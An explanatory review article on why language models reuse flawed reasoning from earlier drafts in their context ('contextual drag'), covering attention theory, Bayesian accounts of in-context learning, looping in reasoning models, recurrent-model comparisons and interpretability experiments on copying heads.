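# Why language models reuse flawed reasoning from their context, and whether prompting can stop it

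## Context, attention and reused reasoning

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. If the text so far contains a wrong solution to a problem, the model's next solution often contains similar errors. This can happen even after the model has correctly written that the first solution was wrong. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave this effect its name.

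*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) opens with a problem familiar to programmers. A user asks a chatbot to fix a bug, and the fix fails. When the user pastes in the error message, the chatbot proposes the same fix again and insists that the code is correct. After several rounds, the user opens a new session, where the chatbot produces a different fix that works immediately.

The story suggests that the old conversation caused the failure, but doesn't show it. Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so a fresh try may succeed by luck, and a user who types the problem out again will probably describe it better. Anthropic tells users of its coding tool, Claude Code, to clear the session after two failed corrections, since by then the context is "polluted with failed approaches", and to start over with a better prompt that includes what they have learned. This is probably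 good advice, but it would be a poor experiment because it changes both the history and the prompt.

A model can also repeat an error because its context leaves out earlier attempts, and the result can look the same as when it copies an error from its context. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes an automated coding system, AIDE, whose debugging prompt covered only the most recent faulty program. In one run, AIDE fixed bug A and introduced bug B, then fixed B and brought back A. The experts who spotted the cycle proposed adding a list of known bugs to the prompt.

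### Tokens and the context

A language model processes text as tokens, chunks about the size of a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software around the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the whole text is written.

The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next token. In a coding session, according to Anthropic's *Using Claude Code*, this includes the standing instructions, the conversation so far, the output of every tool, and every file the model has read. It also includes the model's own earlier output, which has no special status. Chat software marks who wrote each turn, and a user can add "that was wrong", but these marks are also tokens in the context, and the model has no separate channel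 that indicates which parts to trust.

Notation from Nam and colleagues makes the comparison between the old session and the new one exact. In it, *x* is the problem, *c* is the rest of the context, and π is the model, treated as a probability distribution over outputs. A clean-slate answer is a sample from π(· | *x*). An answer written with a draft (an earlier solution to the same problem) in the context is a sample from π(· | *x*, *c*). The draft's influence is the difference between the two distributions, and its harm is the part of that difference that makes the answers worse.

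Models can also write drafts for themselves. In a chain of thought, a model writes intermediate steps before its final answer, and each step joins the context and can influence the next. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well, such as a correct final answer to a maths problem. The resulting chains of thought are long, and *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) notes that they contain reflection and the correction of mistakes. A reasoning model can therefore check a bad draft and backtrack, but it also fills its own context with abandoned attempts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these may influence the rest of the chain much as a draft in the prompt does.

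### What attention computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. The vector starts out representing the token at that position and picks up further information as it passes through the network. Attention is the step that moves information between positions.

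From each position's vector the network computes three more, by multiplying it with matrices of learned weights. Roughly, the query encodes what would be relevant at this position, the key encodes what other positions can match it on, and the value holds the information it can pass along. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the formula is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

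where *d* is the length of a query or key vector. For a single position the calculation has four steps:

1. Take the dot product of this position's query with the key at every position: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A high score means a close match.
2. Divide each score by √*d*. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a dot product has variance *d*, so long vectors would otherwise produce extreme scores, which make training difficult.
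3. Apply the softmax: raise *e* to the power of each score and divide by the total. The results are positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. Multiply each position's value by its weight and add them all up.

A model that generates text must not use later positions, so it sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. Earlier positions always get a weight above zero, though it may be negligible. When a draft is followed by a verdict rejecting it, the verdict can change how later positions use the draft's vectors, but it can't change the vectors themselves, because each depends only on the text up to its own position.

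The attention formula scores how well a query vector matches a key vector, and it has no term for whether a passage is true. A model could still discount a bad passage, because by the upper layers a query may carry the information that the draft was wrong and so match the draft's keys less closely. Whether training produces such queries is an empirical question.

An attention head is a unit that carries out this calculation. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, so that different heads could pick out different relations in the text. A layer consists of a set of heads followed by a small feed-forward network. Their model had two stacks of six layers, one to process the source sentence and one to generate the translation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into probabilities for the next token.

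The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so tokens before the current one can affect the next token only through attention. Attention is therefore necessarily involved whenever a model reuses a draft. A stronger claim worth testing is that attention, as transformers implement it, makes reuse hard to avoid, so the problem comes from the architecture and would persist even if training changed.

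### In-context learning and its side effect

A model should usually use its context. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, used the term in-context learning for a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. In the "few-shot" version the prompt holds typically 10 to 100 worked examples, in the "one-shot" version a single example, and in the "zero-shot" version only an instruction. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) describe a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then gives "goodbye" alone. The model has to infer the relation from the pairs and apply it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that only the hidden states, which are vectors inside the network, change during this process, while the weights stay fixed.

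Lampinen and colleagues define in-context learning much more broadly, to include following instructions and working out what a pronoun refers to. They argue that training on any data in which earlier text helps to predict later text will produce some in-context learning, and ordinary language is full of such dependencies, including parallel passages.

In a textbook, one worked solution is good evidence of how the next will go. A model that has learned to use that evidence will presumably keep using it when the earlier solution is a wrong draft. Cheng and colleagues describe contextual drag as a failure mode of in-context learning, in which models rely too heavily on context that is coherent but incorrect. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context stickiness" for a closely related problem, in which examples of one task early in a prompt make it harder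 for the model to adapt to a different task later.

The problem is awkward to fix because a model that ignored its context to avoid flawed reasoning would also ignore the user's question. Ideally, the model would keep the problem statement and the fact that a method failed, but disregard the method itself.

### Answers, strings and structures

"Reusing a draft" can mean several things. Suppose a shop takes 20% off a coat's price and then 10% off the reduced price, leaving it at $72. The original price was $100 (72 divided by 0.9, then by 0.8). A wrong draft adds the percentages back instead, calculating 72 × 1.1 = 79.20 and then 79.20 × 1.2 = 95.04.

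A new attempt may reuse the answer, ending on $95.04 whatever steps it shows. It may reuse a string of tokens, such as the line "72 × 1.1 = 79.20". Or it may reuse the structure, meaning the order of operations or the choice of method. An attempt that adds the discounts together and gets 72 × 1.3 = $93.60 shares no line or answer with the draft, yet it makes the same mistake of taking percentages of the sale price. Comparing final answers or searching for copied text would miss this. Reuse of structure is also the hardest to fault, because a draft with a single arithmetic error may have the right method.

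*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026), which concerns training a model with drafts in its context, uses three terms for how a draft can affect a model. A model takes a "copying shortcut" when it extracts the visible answer without reasoning. It is in an "anchoring trap" when it stays close to a wrong line of reasoning and edits it as little as possible. A correct draft for a different problem can act as a "reasoning analogy", from which the model can reuse mainly the structure.

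### Noticing an error and escaping it

A model surely sometimes repeats an error because it failed to notice it, but not always. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from educational psychology between error detection, recognising that something is wrong, and error correction, producing a better response. One can occur without the other. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) adds a third ability, localization, or finding where the error is. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) divides what happens after detection into two steps: the model may or may not find a better line of reasoning, and if it does, it may or may not adopt it.

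Escaping a draft's influence is also different from correcting the draft. A model that rejects a draft and then fails again may find the problem too hard, and would have failed without the draft too. Detecting the draft's influence therefore requires comparing the same model on the same problem with and without the draft. Cheng and colleagues suggest that verification may be a "local judgment", meaning that the model correctly writes that the draft is wrong, but the draft still shapes the reasoning that follows. They liken this to anchoring in people, where information continues to influence decisions after someone has explicitly discredited it.

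The right remedy depends on whether models reuse flawed reasoning only because they fail to detect the errors. If so, an error signal, an explicit statement that the draft is wrong, should fix the problem. If the draft still influences the model after it detects the errors, the signal won't be enough, but deleting the draft may work.

### Where failed attempts pile up

Many AI systems put failed attempts into the context on purpose. In a self-refinement loop, a model writes a solution, criticises it, and writes another with the first still in its context. This assumes that seeing a mistake helps the model avoid it. If earlier drafts influence the model strongly enough, each round may start from a worse draft than the one before. A simple alternative is blind resampling, which gives the model the original prompt again without the failed attempt.

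Coding agents accumulate failures on a larger scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model joined to a harness, the code that builds each prompt, calls tools and loops the model through reasoning, acting and observing without a person steering each step. Every failed patch and error message may stay in the context for the next pass. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) tests "fresh starts", which wipe the conversation and keep only the original problem statement. The hypothesis is that this moves the model from exploiting a failing approach to exploring others.

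Anthropic also warns of "context rot", a decline in performance as the context grows. It attributes this to attention spreading over more tokens and to old, irrelevant material. A long debugging session has both context rot and contextual drag, so a fair test of contextual drag has to separate the two, for instance by comparing wrong drafts with correct drafts of similar length.

When models read each other's work, one model can build on another's error. This can happen when a system merges several models' solutions or when one model reviews another. Anthropic recommends giving the reviewer a fresh context that contains the changed code and the criteria for judging it, but none of the reasoning behind the change. A reviewer that has read a flawed argument may judge the work less independently.

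### Two questions

Why do models reuse flawed reasoning, and in particular, is attention to blame? And can a differently worded prompt stop it?

Evidence on why models reuse flawed reasoning comes from mathematical theory, interventions on the network, and behavioural experiments. Theory can establish what attention can or must do, usually in simplified models. Researchers can also intervene on attention heads, for example by ablating them (switching them off) to see what changes. They have studied induction heads this way, which find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Such interventions can show that a component causes copying. Experiments with planted drafts, and studies of models continuing after their own mistakes, measure how large the effect is in practice, but they can't by themselves locate it in the network. Cheng and colleagues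 call the attention mechanism a "plausible explanation", and behavioural evidence alone doesn't justify a much stronger claim.

Direct tests of whether prompting can stop this reuse label a draft as wrong, or instruct the model how to treat it, and then compare its answers with the answers it gives without the draft. Experiments that edit the context or retrain the model provide a useful contrast. If deleting the draft restores performance and no wording does, then prompting has a real limit, at least for that model. Even this result wouldn't show that attention is the cause, since a model with the same architecture but different training might follow the same instructions.

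## What theory says about why earlier reasoning keeps its influence

A transformer can add text to its context but can't remove any. If a model writes "this solution is incorrect" after a draft, the keys and values stored for the draft don't change, and the verdict only adds new ones.

The softmax can't give the draft zero weight either. Suppose the scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example belong to the draft, the problem statement and the verdict, in that order. The draft then gets a weight of 0.67. If the verdict works as intended, later queries match the draft less well. Even if that lowers the draft's score to 0, its weight is still 1/(1 + *e* + 1), or 0.21.

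This no-erasure argument correctly shows that the draft remains available to every later token, but it doesn't show how much the model uses the draft. The formula allows the draft's score to drop to about −3.3, which would make its weight 0.01, or to −20, which would make the weight less than one in a billion.

### From weight to influence

Even a weight of 0.21 on the draft may have no effect. A head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Once the draft's score has dropped to 0, the draft and the verdict both have a weight of 0.21, so they would cancel if their value vectors were exact opposites. This is possible in principle because, by the upper layers, the vector at the verdict's position can carry information about the draft. Later layers can also subtract what an earlier head has copied.

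Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Gap Correction Helps*, derived a limit on how much added text can change a model's output. They simplified the transformer to one layer and let a single vector *t* stand for the added text and another, *x*, for the user's question:

$$\|g\| \le L\,\alpha\,\|W_O\|\,\|v_t - v_x\|$$

Here *g* is the change in the output, α is the attention weight from the question to the text, and the *v* terms are the value vectors. *W<sub>O</sub>* is the matrix that feeds the head's output back into the network, and *L* limits how much the feed-forward network can amplify a change. If the text and the question have the same value vector, the text doesn't change the output, whatever its attention weight. In a deeper model, each layer adds a similar term, which the layers above rescale.

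On four models of about 8 billion parameters, the size of the change correlated with α‖*v<sub>t</sub>* − *v<sub>x</sub>*‖ at 0.77, though many examples changed far less than the limit allows. A draft with a high attention weight may therefore have little influence, so a plot of attention weights can't establish how much influence it has. Intervening on attention heads can provide better evidence, as with "false induction heads", which copy wrong answers from the prompt.

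Wang and colleagues also worked out when added text reduces an error. Let *e* be the model's error without the text, and ρ the cosine of the angle between *g* and the direction that would correct the error. The text helps exactly when ‖*g*‖/(2‖*e*‖) is less than ρ. If ρ is 0.5, the text helps only when the change *g* is smaller than the original error, because a larger change overshoots. A draft with a partly sound method could therefore help a model that gives it moderate weight but hurt one that relies on it heavily.

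The order of the text may also matter. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models contexts containing conflicting evidence. The models consistently favoured the earlier evidence, although their internal representations partly reflected the conflict. A verdict always comes after the draft it rejects, so the same bias would favour the draft. This is an extrapolation, since a verdict on a solution differs from a second piece of evidence.

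### How little misleading text it takes

Most contexts contain more than a draft and a verdict, and it would be natural to expect a short wrong passage to have little effect in a long text. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) give a reason to doubt this. They hid a passage containing the answer to a question among distractors. Some were "hard", meaning Wikipedia passages on the right topic that lacked the answer, and the rest were random passages or filler such as "The grass is green." If a fraction *p* of the distractors is hard, the attention weight on the useful passage is roughly

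$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c}$$

where *a* and *b* are the contributions that the distractors would make if all were easy or all were hard, and *c* comes from the remaining text. A distractor's contribution shrinks exponentially as its score falls below that of the useful passage. Hard distractors score closer to the useful passage, so *b* is larger than *a*, and the curve drops most steeply at the start.

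Gao and colleagues measured attention scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the 1–2% of heads that contribute most to retrieval. Filler scored about 7 to 10 below the useful passage, and hard distractors only 2 to 3 below. The average difference of 5.83 between the two kinds means that a hard token gets about *e*<sup>5.83</sup>, or 340, times as much attention as a filler token. When a tenth of the distractors are hard, they get about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors.

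Accuracy followed a similar curve. In one test with contexts of 128,000 tokens, the first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's total accuracy loss. When the researchers cut contexts from 131,000 tokens to 47,000, accuracy improved about equally whether they removed hard distractors or random passages, so the gain came from the shorter context. Removing hard distractors had a clear advantage only when almost none remained. The researchers also tried to favour the useful passage by dividing every score by 0.9, which sharpens the softmax. This lowered accuracy throughout, which they attribute to the model having been trained with the ordinary softmax.

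A wrong draft repeats the problem's numbers and terms, so it presumably competes for attention at least as strongly as a Wikipedia passage on the same topic. If so, deleting most of the failed patches from a coding session might help much less than deleting all of them. But Gao and colleagues tested only question answering, and they list code and multi-turn dialogue as open questions. Their formula describes how a useful passage loses attention, but it doesn't explain why a model would adopt the method of a misleading one.

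The length of the context may itself cause errors. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) model mistakes on repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, as small inaccuracies in attention that accumulate over the context until the model picks a wrong token. Their formula, with two fitted parameters, matched the accuracy of three reasoning models on most of eight tasks. But these inaccuracies would presumably accumulate whether the earlier reasoning was right or wrong, so they can't explain why new errors resemble old ones.

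### The draft as evidence

Attention can carry a rejected method forward, but this doesn't explain why training would produce a model that lets it. One possible reason is that the draft is evidence about what comes next. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents are coherent. A biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. They call the hidden pattern behind a document its concept. A model that predicts text well has to infer the concept from what it has read so far, and then average its predictions over the concepts that remain plausible:

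$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

Each example in the prompt shifts probability towards the concepts that fit it. Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples grows, the prediction approaches the best possible one. The proof assumes that:

- each concept generates text through a hidden Markov model, a simple process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each
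- the language model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly
- the prompt's concept is among those in training, and the examples distinguish it from the others clearly enough to outweigh the unnatural jumps between examples.

They also trained small models on synthetic text generated from five concepts. The models learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. Models trained on text from a single concept, or on random transitions, lacked this ability. The models also failed to learn from examples of concepts that were absent from the training text.

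An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce contextual drag. Suppose that, given only the problem, a model has a 0.3 probability of using a certain wrong method (odds of 3 to 7). A draft that uses the method multiplies the odds by 10, raising the probability to 0.81. A label saying "incorrect" then divides the odds by 3, lowering the probability to 0.59. The label helps, but the model is still about twice as likely to use the wrong method as it was before it saw the draft. To cancel the draft's effect, the label would have to divide the odds by 10.

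A label marking a draft as wrong may have less influence than the draft itself because, in ordinary documents, a rejected attempt often precedes another of the same kind. A student corrects the arithmetic but keeps the method, or a programmer patches the same function again. For a model that has learned this pattern, reusing the method is accurate text prediction, even if it is a bad way to solve the problem. This explanation is a guess about training data, and it suggests that the damage isn't inevitable. Bayes' rule doesn't limit how strong a label can be, so a model trained on documents in which rejected methods never return could divide the odds of reuse by a thousand.

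Citing Xie's work, Cheng and colleagues suggest that models come to rely on coherent context during pretraining, and that this explains why correct drafts help a lot while incorrect ones do lasting harm. But this extends the theory beyond what Xie and colleagues studied, which was short examples that all followed the same concept, without wrong solutions or verdicts.

Researchers also disagree about whether language models are Bayesian at all. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work in which transformers mimicked a Bayesian predictor. But *AutoElicit* (2024) reports evidence that large language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, this property means that a learner can't expect its predictions to drift in a known direction as more data arrives. The Bayesian account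 may still be a useful approximation, but exact numbers from it deserve little trust.

### When a failed attempt should help

On the Bayesian view a failed attempt can also be useful, provided the model learns where it went wrong. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, asked how many attempts a model needs if it keeps all its failures in the context, compared with blind resampling. In their model, a solution is a path of up to *n* steps with at most *W* options at each. After each failure, the model reflects and marks one step as invalid. Its score for taking step *a* after the partial solution *h* is then

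$$\ell(a \mid h) = \ell_0(a \mid h) - \eta\,N(h,a)$$

where ℓ<sub>0</sub> is the original score and *N* counts how often the model has marked that step. Each mark divides the odds of the step by *e*<sup>η</sup>.

The results depend on how early the reflections find the error, because rejecting step 2 rules out everything that could follow it, while rejecting step 39 rules out only a few endings. Suppose a solution takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.7. Blind resampling then succeeds about once in 1.6 million tries. If reflection finds only errors in the second half of the solution until it has eliminated them all, the chance of getting the first step right stays at 0.7 for the first 2<sup>20</sup> attempts (about a million), even if the model keeps its failed attempts.

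If reflection does find the earliest wrong step reasonably often, the number of attempts needed is at most of the order of

$$nW\left(m_r + \frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{\eta\,p_r}\right) + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{p_r^2}$$

leaving out some logarithmic factors. Here *p<sub>r</sub>* is the probability that a reflection finds the earliest wrong step, once the model has already failed on it *m<sub>r</sub>* times. The original model gives a correct next step a probability of at least γ, and δ is the accepted risk of failing anyway. The total grows in proportion to the length of the solution, where blind resampling grows exponentially. Praise is riskier than criticism in this framework: if a model marks a wrong step as promising and raises its score, its chance of success falls.

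Wolf and colleagues also derive that the best value of η in an idealised model of noisy reflections is log(*p<sub>r</sub>*/(1 − *p<sub>r</sub>*)). A reflection that is right three times out of four should divide the odds by 3, like the label in the illustration above, and one that is right 99 times out of 100 should divide them by 99. An ideal reasoner would therefore discount a method much more heavily after a reliable verdict than after a less reliable one.

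The score is limited as an explanation of contextual drag because it has no term for the influence of the draft itself. A step becomes less likely when the model marks it as invalid, but never becomes more likely because it appeared in the context. In the illustration, its appearance multiplied the odds by 10. If the score included that effect, each failed attempt, with its verdict, would multiply the odds of a repeat by 10/3. Whether failures help or hurt would then depend on whether the verdict or the step's appearance has the larger effect.

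The theory also assumes that the model never resumes from a partial solution it has already marked as invalid. Wolf and colleagues checked this in three reasoning models' failed attempts at AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) resumed from such a solution in 83% of its failed attempts, and the largest (14 billion) did so in 44%. With random sampling, the figures were 48% and 28%. These percentages cover only failed attempts, so they don't measure how often the models do this overall.

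When the researchers prompted a model to reconsider its answer over several rounds, with its earlier attempts still in the context, its estimated success rate rose from below 5% to nearly 100% on some problems but stayed flat or fell on others. A transformer can therefore, at least sometimes, overcome the influence of its earlier reasoning without having that reasoning removed from the context.

### Repeating an error without copying it

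A model that returns to the same mistake may not be copying it. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues trained transformers with about 85 million parameters to find paths through a star graph, in which several separate paths lead away from a central root and one of them ends at the goal. The model receives the list of connections, a start and a goal, and writes out a walk. In one version, each training walk takes one of five paths at random, follows it to its end, and returns to the start if the goal isn't there.

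A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2 at every visit to the root. The trained model came close, with errors of perhaps 0.05, but it tended to favour the same paths on each visit. Greedy decoding turned these small biases into loops. The model visited its favourite path nearly 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal only 44% of the time. With some randomness it reached the goal about 99% of the time. (These figures come from a corrected version, for which the researchers retrained the models after finding a fault in how they had handled padding tokens.)

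A model that repeats an earlier choice may be copying it from the context or making the same learned error again. To separate the two, Pipis and colleagues looked at the second most probable option, which greedy decoding never selects. It was the same on consecutive visits 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the top option. The model had never acted on its second choice, so it can't have been copying it, and much of the repetition must come from errors in what it had learned. This matters for measuring contextual drag because two attempts by the same model will often resemble each other when the same weights produced both. A resemblance to the draft isn't by itself evidence that the draft had an influence.

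Loops can also arise because the right step is hard to learn. In another version, the training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that can't tell which of the five paths is correct splits the 0.7 evenly between them, giving each 0.14, so jumping back becomes the most probable single action. Greedy decoding reached the goal in about 5% of cases, worse than the 20% expected from choosing a path at random. Something similar may happen when a reasoning model keeps restating a fact it has already established because it can't find the next step of a proof.

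Once a model starts looping, the repetition in its context can make it more likely to keep looping. When one training example in a thousand was a walk that only looped, the model's probability of jumping back rose towards 1 as its own loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. Even this small share of repetitive text taught the model that repetition predicts more repetition.

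Training could also remove the loops. Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that, on each return to the root, paths already visited were slightly less likely than new ones, by a margin of 0.1. The transformer trained on these walks never revisited a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. It had to use the record of its failed attempts, still in its context, to avoid repeating them.

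The task is far simpler than real reasoning, but evidence from full-sized models also points to training. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on outputs from the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses with greedy decoding, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. Both are transformers, so attention alone can't explain the gap, although the difference in size may explain part of it.

### Would another architecture reset?

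Cheng and colleagues go further than these theories, suggesting that contextual drag reflects "a fundamental limitation of current attention-based architectures", which cannot truly reset the reasoning state whatever verification the model does. This is a conjecture, which they offer as a direction for future work. They did not compare architectures, and they allow that a change in training might solve the problem. If "reset" means deleting the draft's stored vectors, the no-erasure argument shows that they are right. If it means answering as though the draft weren't there, the star-graph result suggests that attention doesn't prevent a model from learning to do something close to it.

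The natural comparison is with recurrent models, which carry a state of fixed size from one token to the next and overwrite it as they go. Mamba is a well-known recent family. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) writes the state of Mamba-2 after *t* tokens as

$$h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_{i:t}\,\bar{B}_i\,x_i$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the input at step *i*, *B̄<sub>i</sub>* determines how the model writes it into the state, and α<sub>*i*:*t*</sub>, between 0 and 1, is the share that survives. If the model halves its state at each step, only about 0.1% of the old content remains after ten tokens. Strictly speaking this isn't erasure either, because the share never reaches zero. It is also a blunt tool: the same decay applies to everything already in the state, so the problem statement fades with the draft unless another part of the model preserves it.

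A model that has a way to forget may not learn to use it well. *Stuffed Mamba* found that Mamba-2 had not learned a robust way to forget, and that in long contexts old tokens interfered with its recall of newer ones. Mamba models may also forget the wrong material. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) tried to reconstruct the input from the models' hidden states and found much greater losses for mathematical tokens than for others, so a model that loses the numbers in a draft may also lose those in the problem.

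Recurrent models seem to be worse at exact copying. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), which examines retrieval failures in Mamba, cites a 2024 paper by Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues subtitled "Transformers are Better than State Space Models at Copying". In a synthetic decision task, *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that a two-layer attention model benefited mainly from a longer context, and Mamba-2 mainly from a larger state. Weaker copying might make a model less likely to reuse a draft's exact lines. It would do less to stop the model from reusing the draft's method, which takes much less memory to store.

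*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) provides the closest test of wrong context. Its prompts contained labelled examples, some of which had an added pattern and unreliable labels. A one-layer Mamba kept its error rate below 1% even when nearly 80% of the examples were corrupted this way, while a one-layer model with linear attention failed once more than half were. This result may not extend to wrong solutions, which usually lack a recognisable mark like the added pattern. The linear attention model also wasn't a standard transformer, because it omitted the softmax.

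Other evidence suggests that recurrent models would have the same problem. Xie and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, on their synthetic text, and the LSTMs were better than the transformers at inferring the concept from the prompt. In one setting, an LSTM with 28 million parameters reached 96% accuracy, against 85% for a transformer with 115 million. The researchers suggest this may be because LSTMs resemble the process that generated the text. Still, if models reuse drafts because they treat them as evidence about what follows, they would have the same reason to do so without attention.

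These comparisons don't settle the conjecture, because none of them examines what different architectures write after seeing the same wrong solution. A direct test would train a transformer, a recurrent model and a hybrid of the two on the same data, show each the same drafts with and without an error label, and compare the results with the answers each model gives without seeing a draft.

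## Experiments on the parts of the network that copy from context

Experiments confirm that attention weights are a poor guide to what influences a model's output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers changed attention patterns drastically without changing a model's predictions. In others, removing the tokens with the highest weights often had little effect, while removing tokens with low weights was sometimes catastrophic. To find out what a head contributes, researchers have to change its output and see how the prediction changes.

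### Reading, removing and replacing activations

Each attention head and each feed-forward network adds its output to the vector at the current position. The vector is therefore a running total, which researchers can inspect or alter after any layer. A method called the logit lens converts the total after layer ℓ into token probabilities, as if the network ended there:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

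Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the running total, LayerNorm rescales it, and *W<sub>U</sub>* is the matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer to produce one score per token, called a logit. Applied layer by layer, the logit lens shows where a prediction appears or changes, but not which component changed it.

The simplest form of ablation sets a head's output to zero. Later layers may never have received a zero there during training, so the model can get worse for reasons unrelated to what the head does. Mean ablation reduces this risk by substituting the head's average output. Kadem and Zheng also note that if two heads do the same thing, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant.

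Activation patching replaces a component's output with the same component's output from another run. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the usual version, in which a "clean" run produces the right answer and a "corrupted" run, with an altered input, produces a wrong one. The researcher copies one activation (an intermediate vector) from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the right answer returns, that activation carries information the model needs.

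### How heads copy a string

Researchers understand induction heads better than any other copying mechanism. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads in different layers. Suppose the wrong draft about the coat is in the context, with its line "72 × 1.1 = 79.20", and a new attempt has just reached "72 ×". If each number and sign is one token, the circuit works like this:

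1. As the model reads the draft, a head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position. The vector at "1.1" now also records that the token before it was "×".
2. At the new "×", the query of the induction head matches positions that record "×" as the preceding token. The head attends to "1.1" and raises its logit.

Once the model has written "1.1", the same steps make "=" more likely, and then "79.20", so one match can lead the model to copy the whole line. The circuit works on any tokens, including random ones, and it copies a wrong line as readily as a correct one.

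Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, or fuzzier versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning. They tested this on 34 transformers, with more than 50,000 ablations. The evidence is causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later ablated the induction heads of three larger models while they predicted synthetic sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then performed at chance, and the one with 3 billion performed much worse than before. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

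### Heads that work against copying

Training also produces heads that make repetition less likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one such head in GPT-2 Small. When the text reads "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" because it is already in the context. The head's query reflects this prediction, so it attends to "love" in the text and lowers that token's logit. This leaves more probability for "war".

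McDougall and colleagues estimate that copy suppression explains 76.9% of what this head does on ordinary web text and makes the model's predictions more accurate overall. Attention can therefore reduce copying as well as cause it, which counts against the idea that the architecture makes reuse hard to avoid.

But copy suppression may do little against a wrong draft. The head responds when the model is about to repeat a token, whether or not the token is right. McDougall and colleagues didn't connect the head to verdicts such as "this solution is incorrect", and they don't explain when it is active or how strongly. Because the head acts on particular tokens, it probably wouldn't stop a new attempt from applying the draft's method to different numbers.

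Copy suppression can also make ablation experiments understate how much a copying head contributes. GPT-2 Small has three heads that copy a name to complete a sentence about two people. When McDougall and colleagues ablated these heads, the suppressing heads no longer had a confident prediction to suppress, so the correct name lost less probability than it otherwise would have. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation, which researchers call self-repair.

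### Wrong examples and the critical layer

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied the internal workings of models as they imitated errors. They gave each model a classification task with worked examples whose labels were consistently wrong. In a toy version, every vegetable in the prompt might be labeled "sport". They tested 11 models, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, on 14 datasets covering tasks such as judging sentiment and identifying topics.

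GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, averaged 66% accuracy when the examples had correct labels and 37% when they had wrong ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples suggested rather than a random one. After 40 examples, it did so twice as often as at the start.

The logit lens showed that in the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and wrong examples. From what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer onward, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. On all but one dataset, reading the answer off after layer 16 gave better results than running the whole model.

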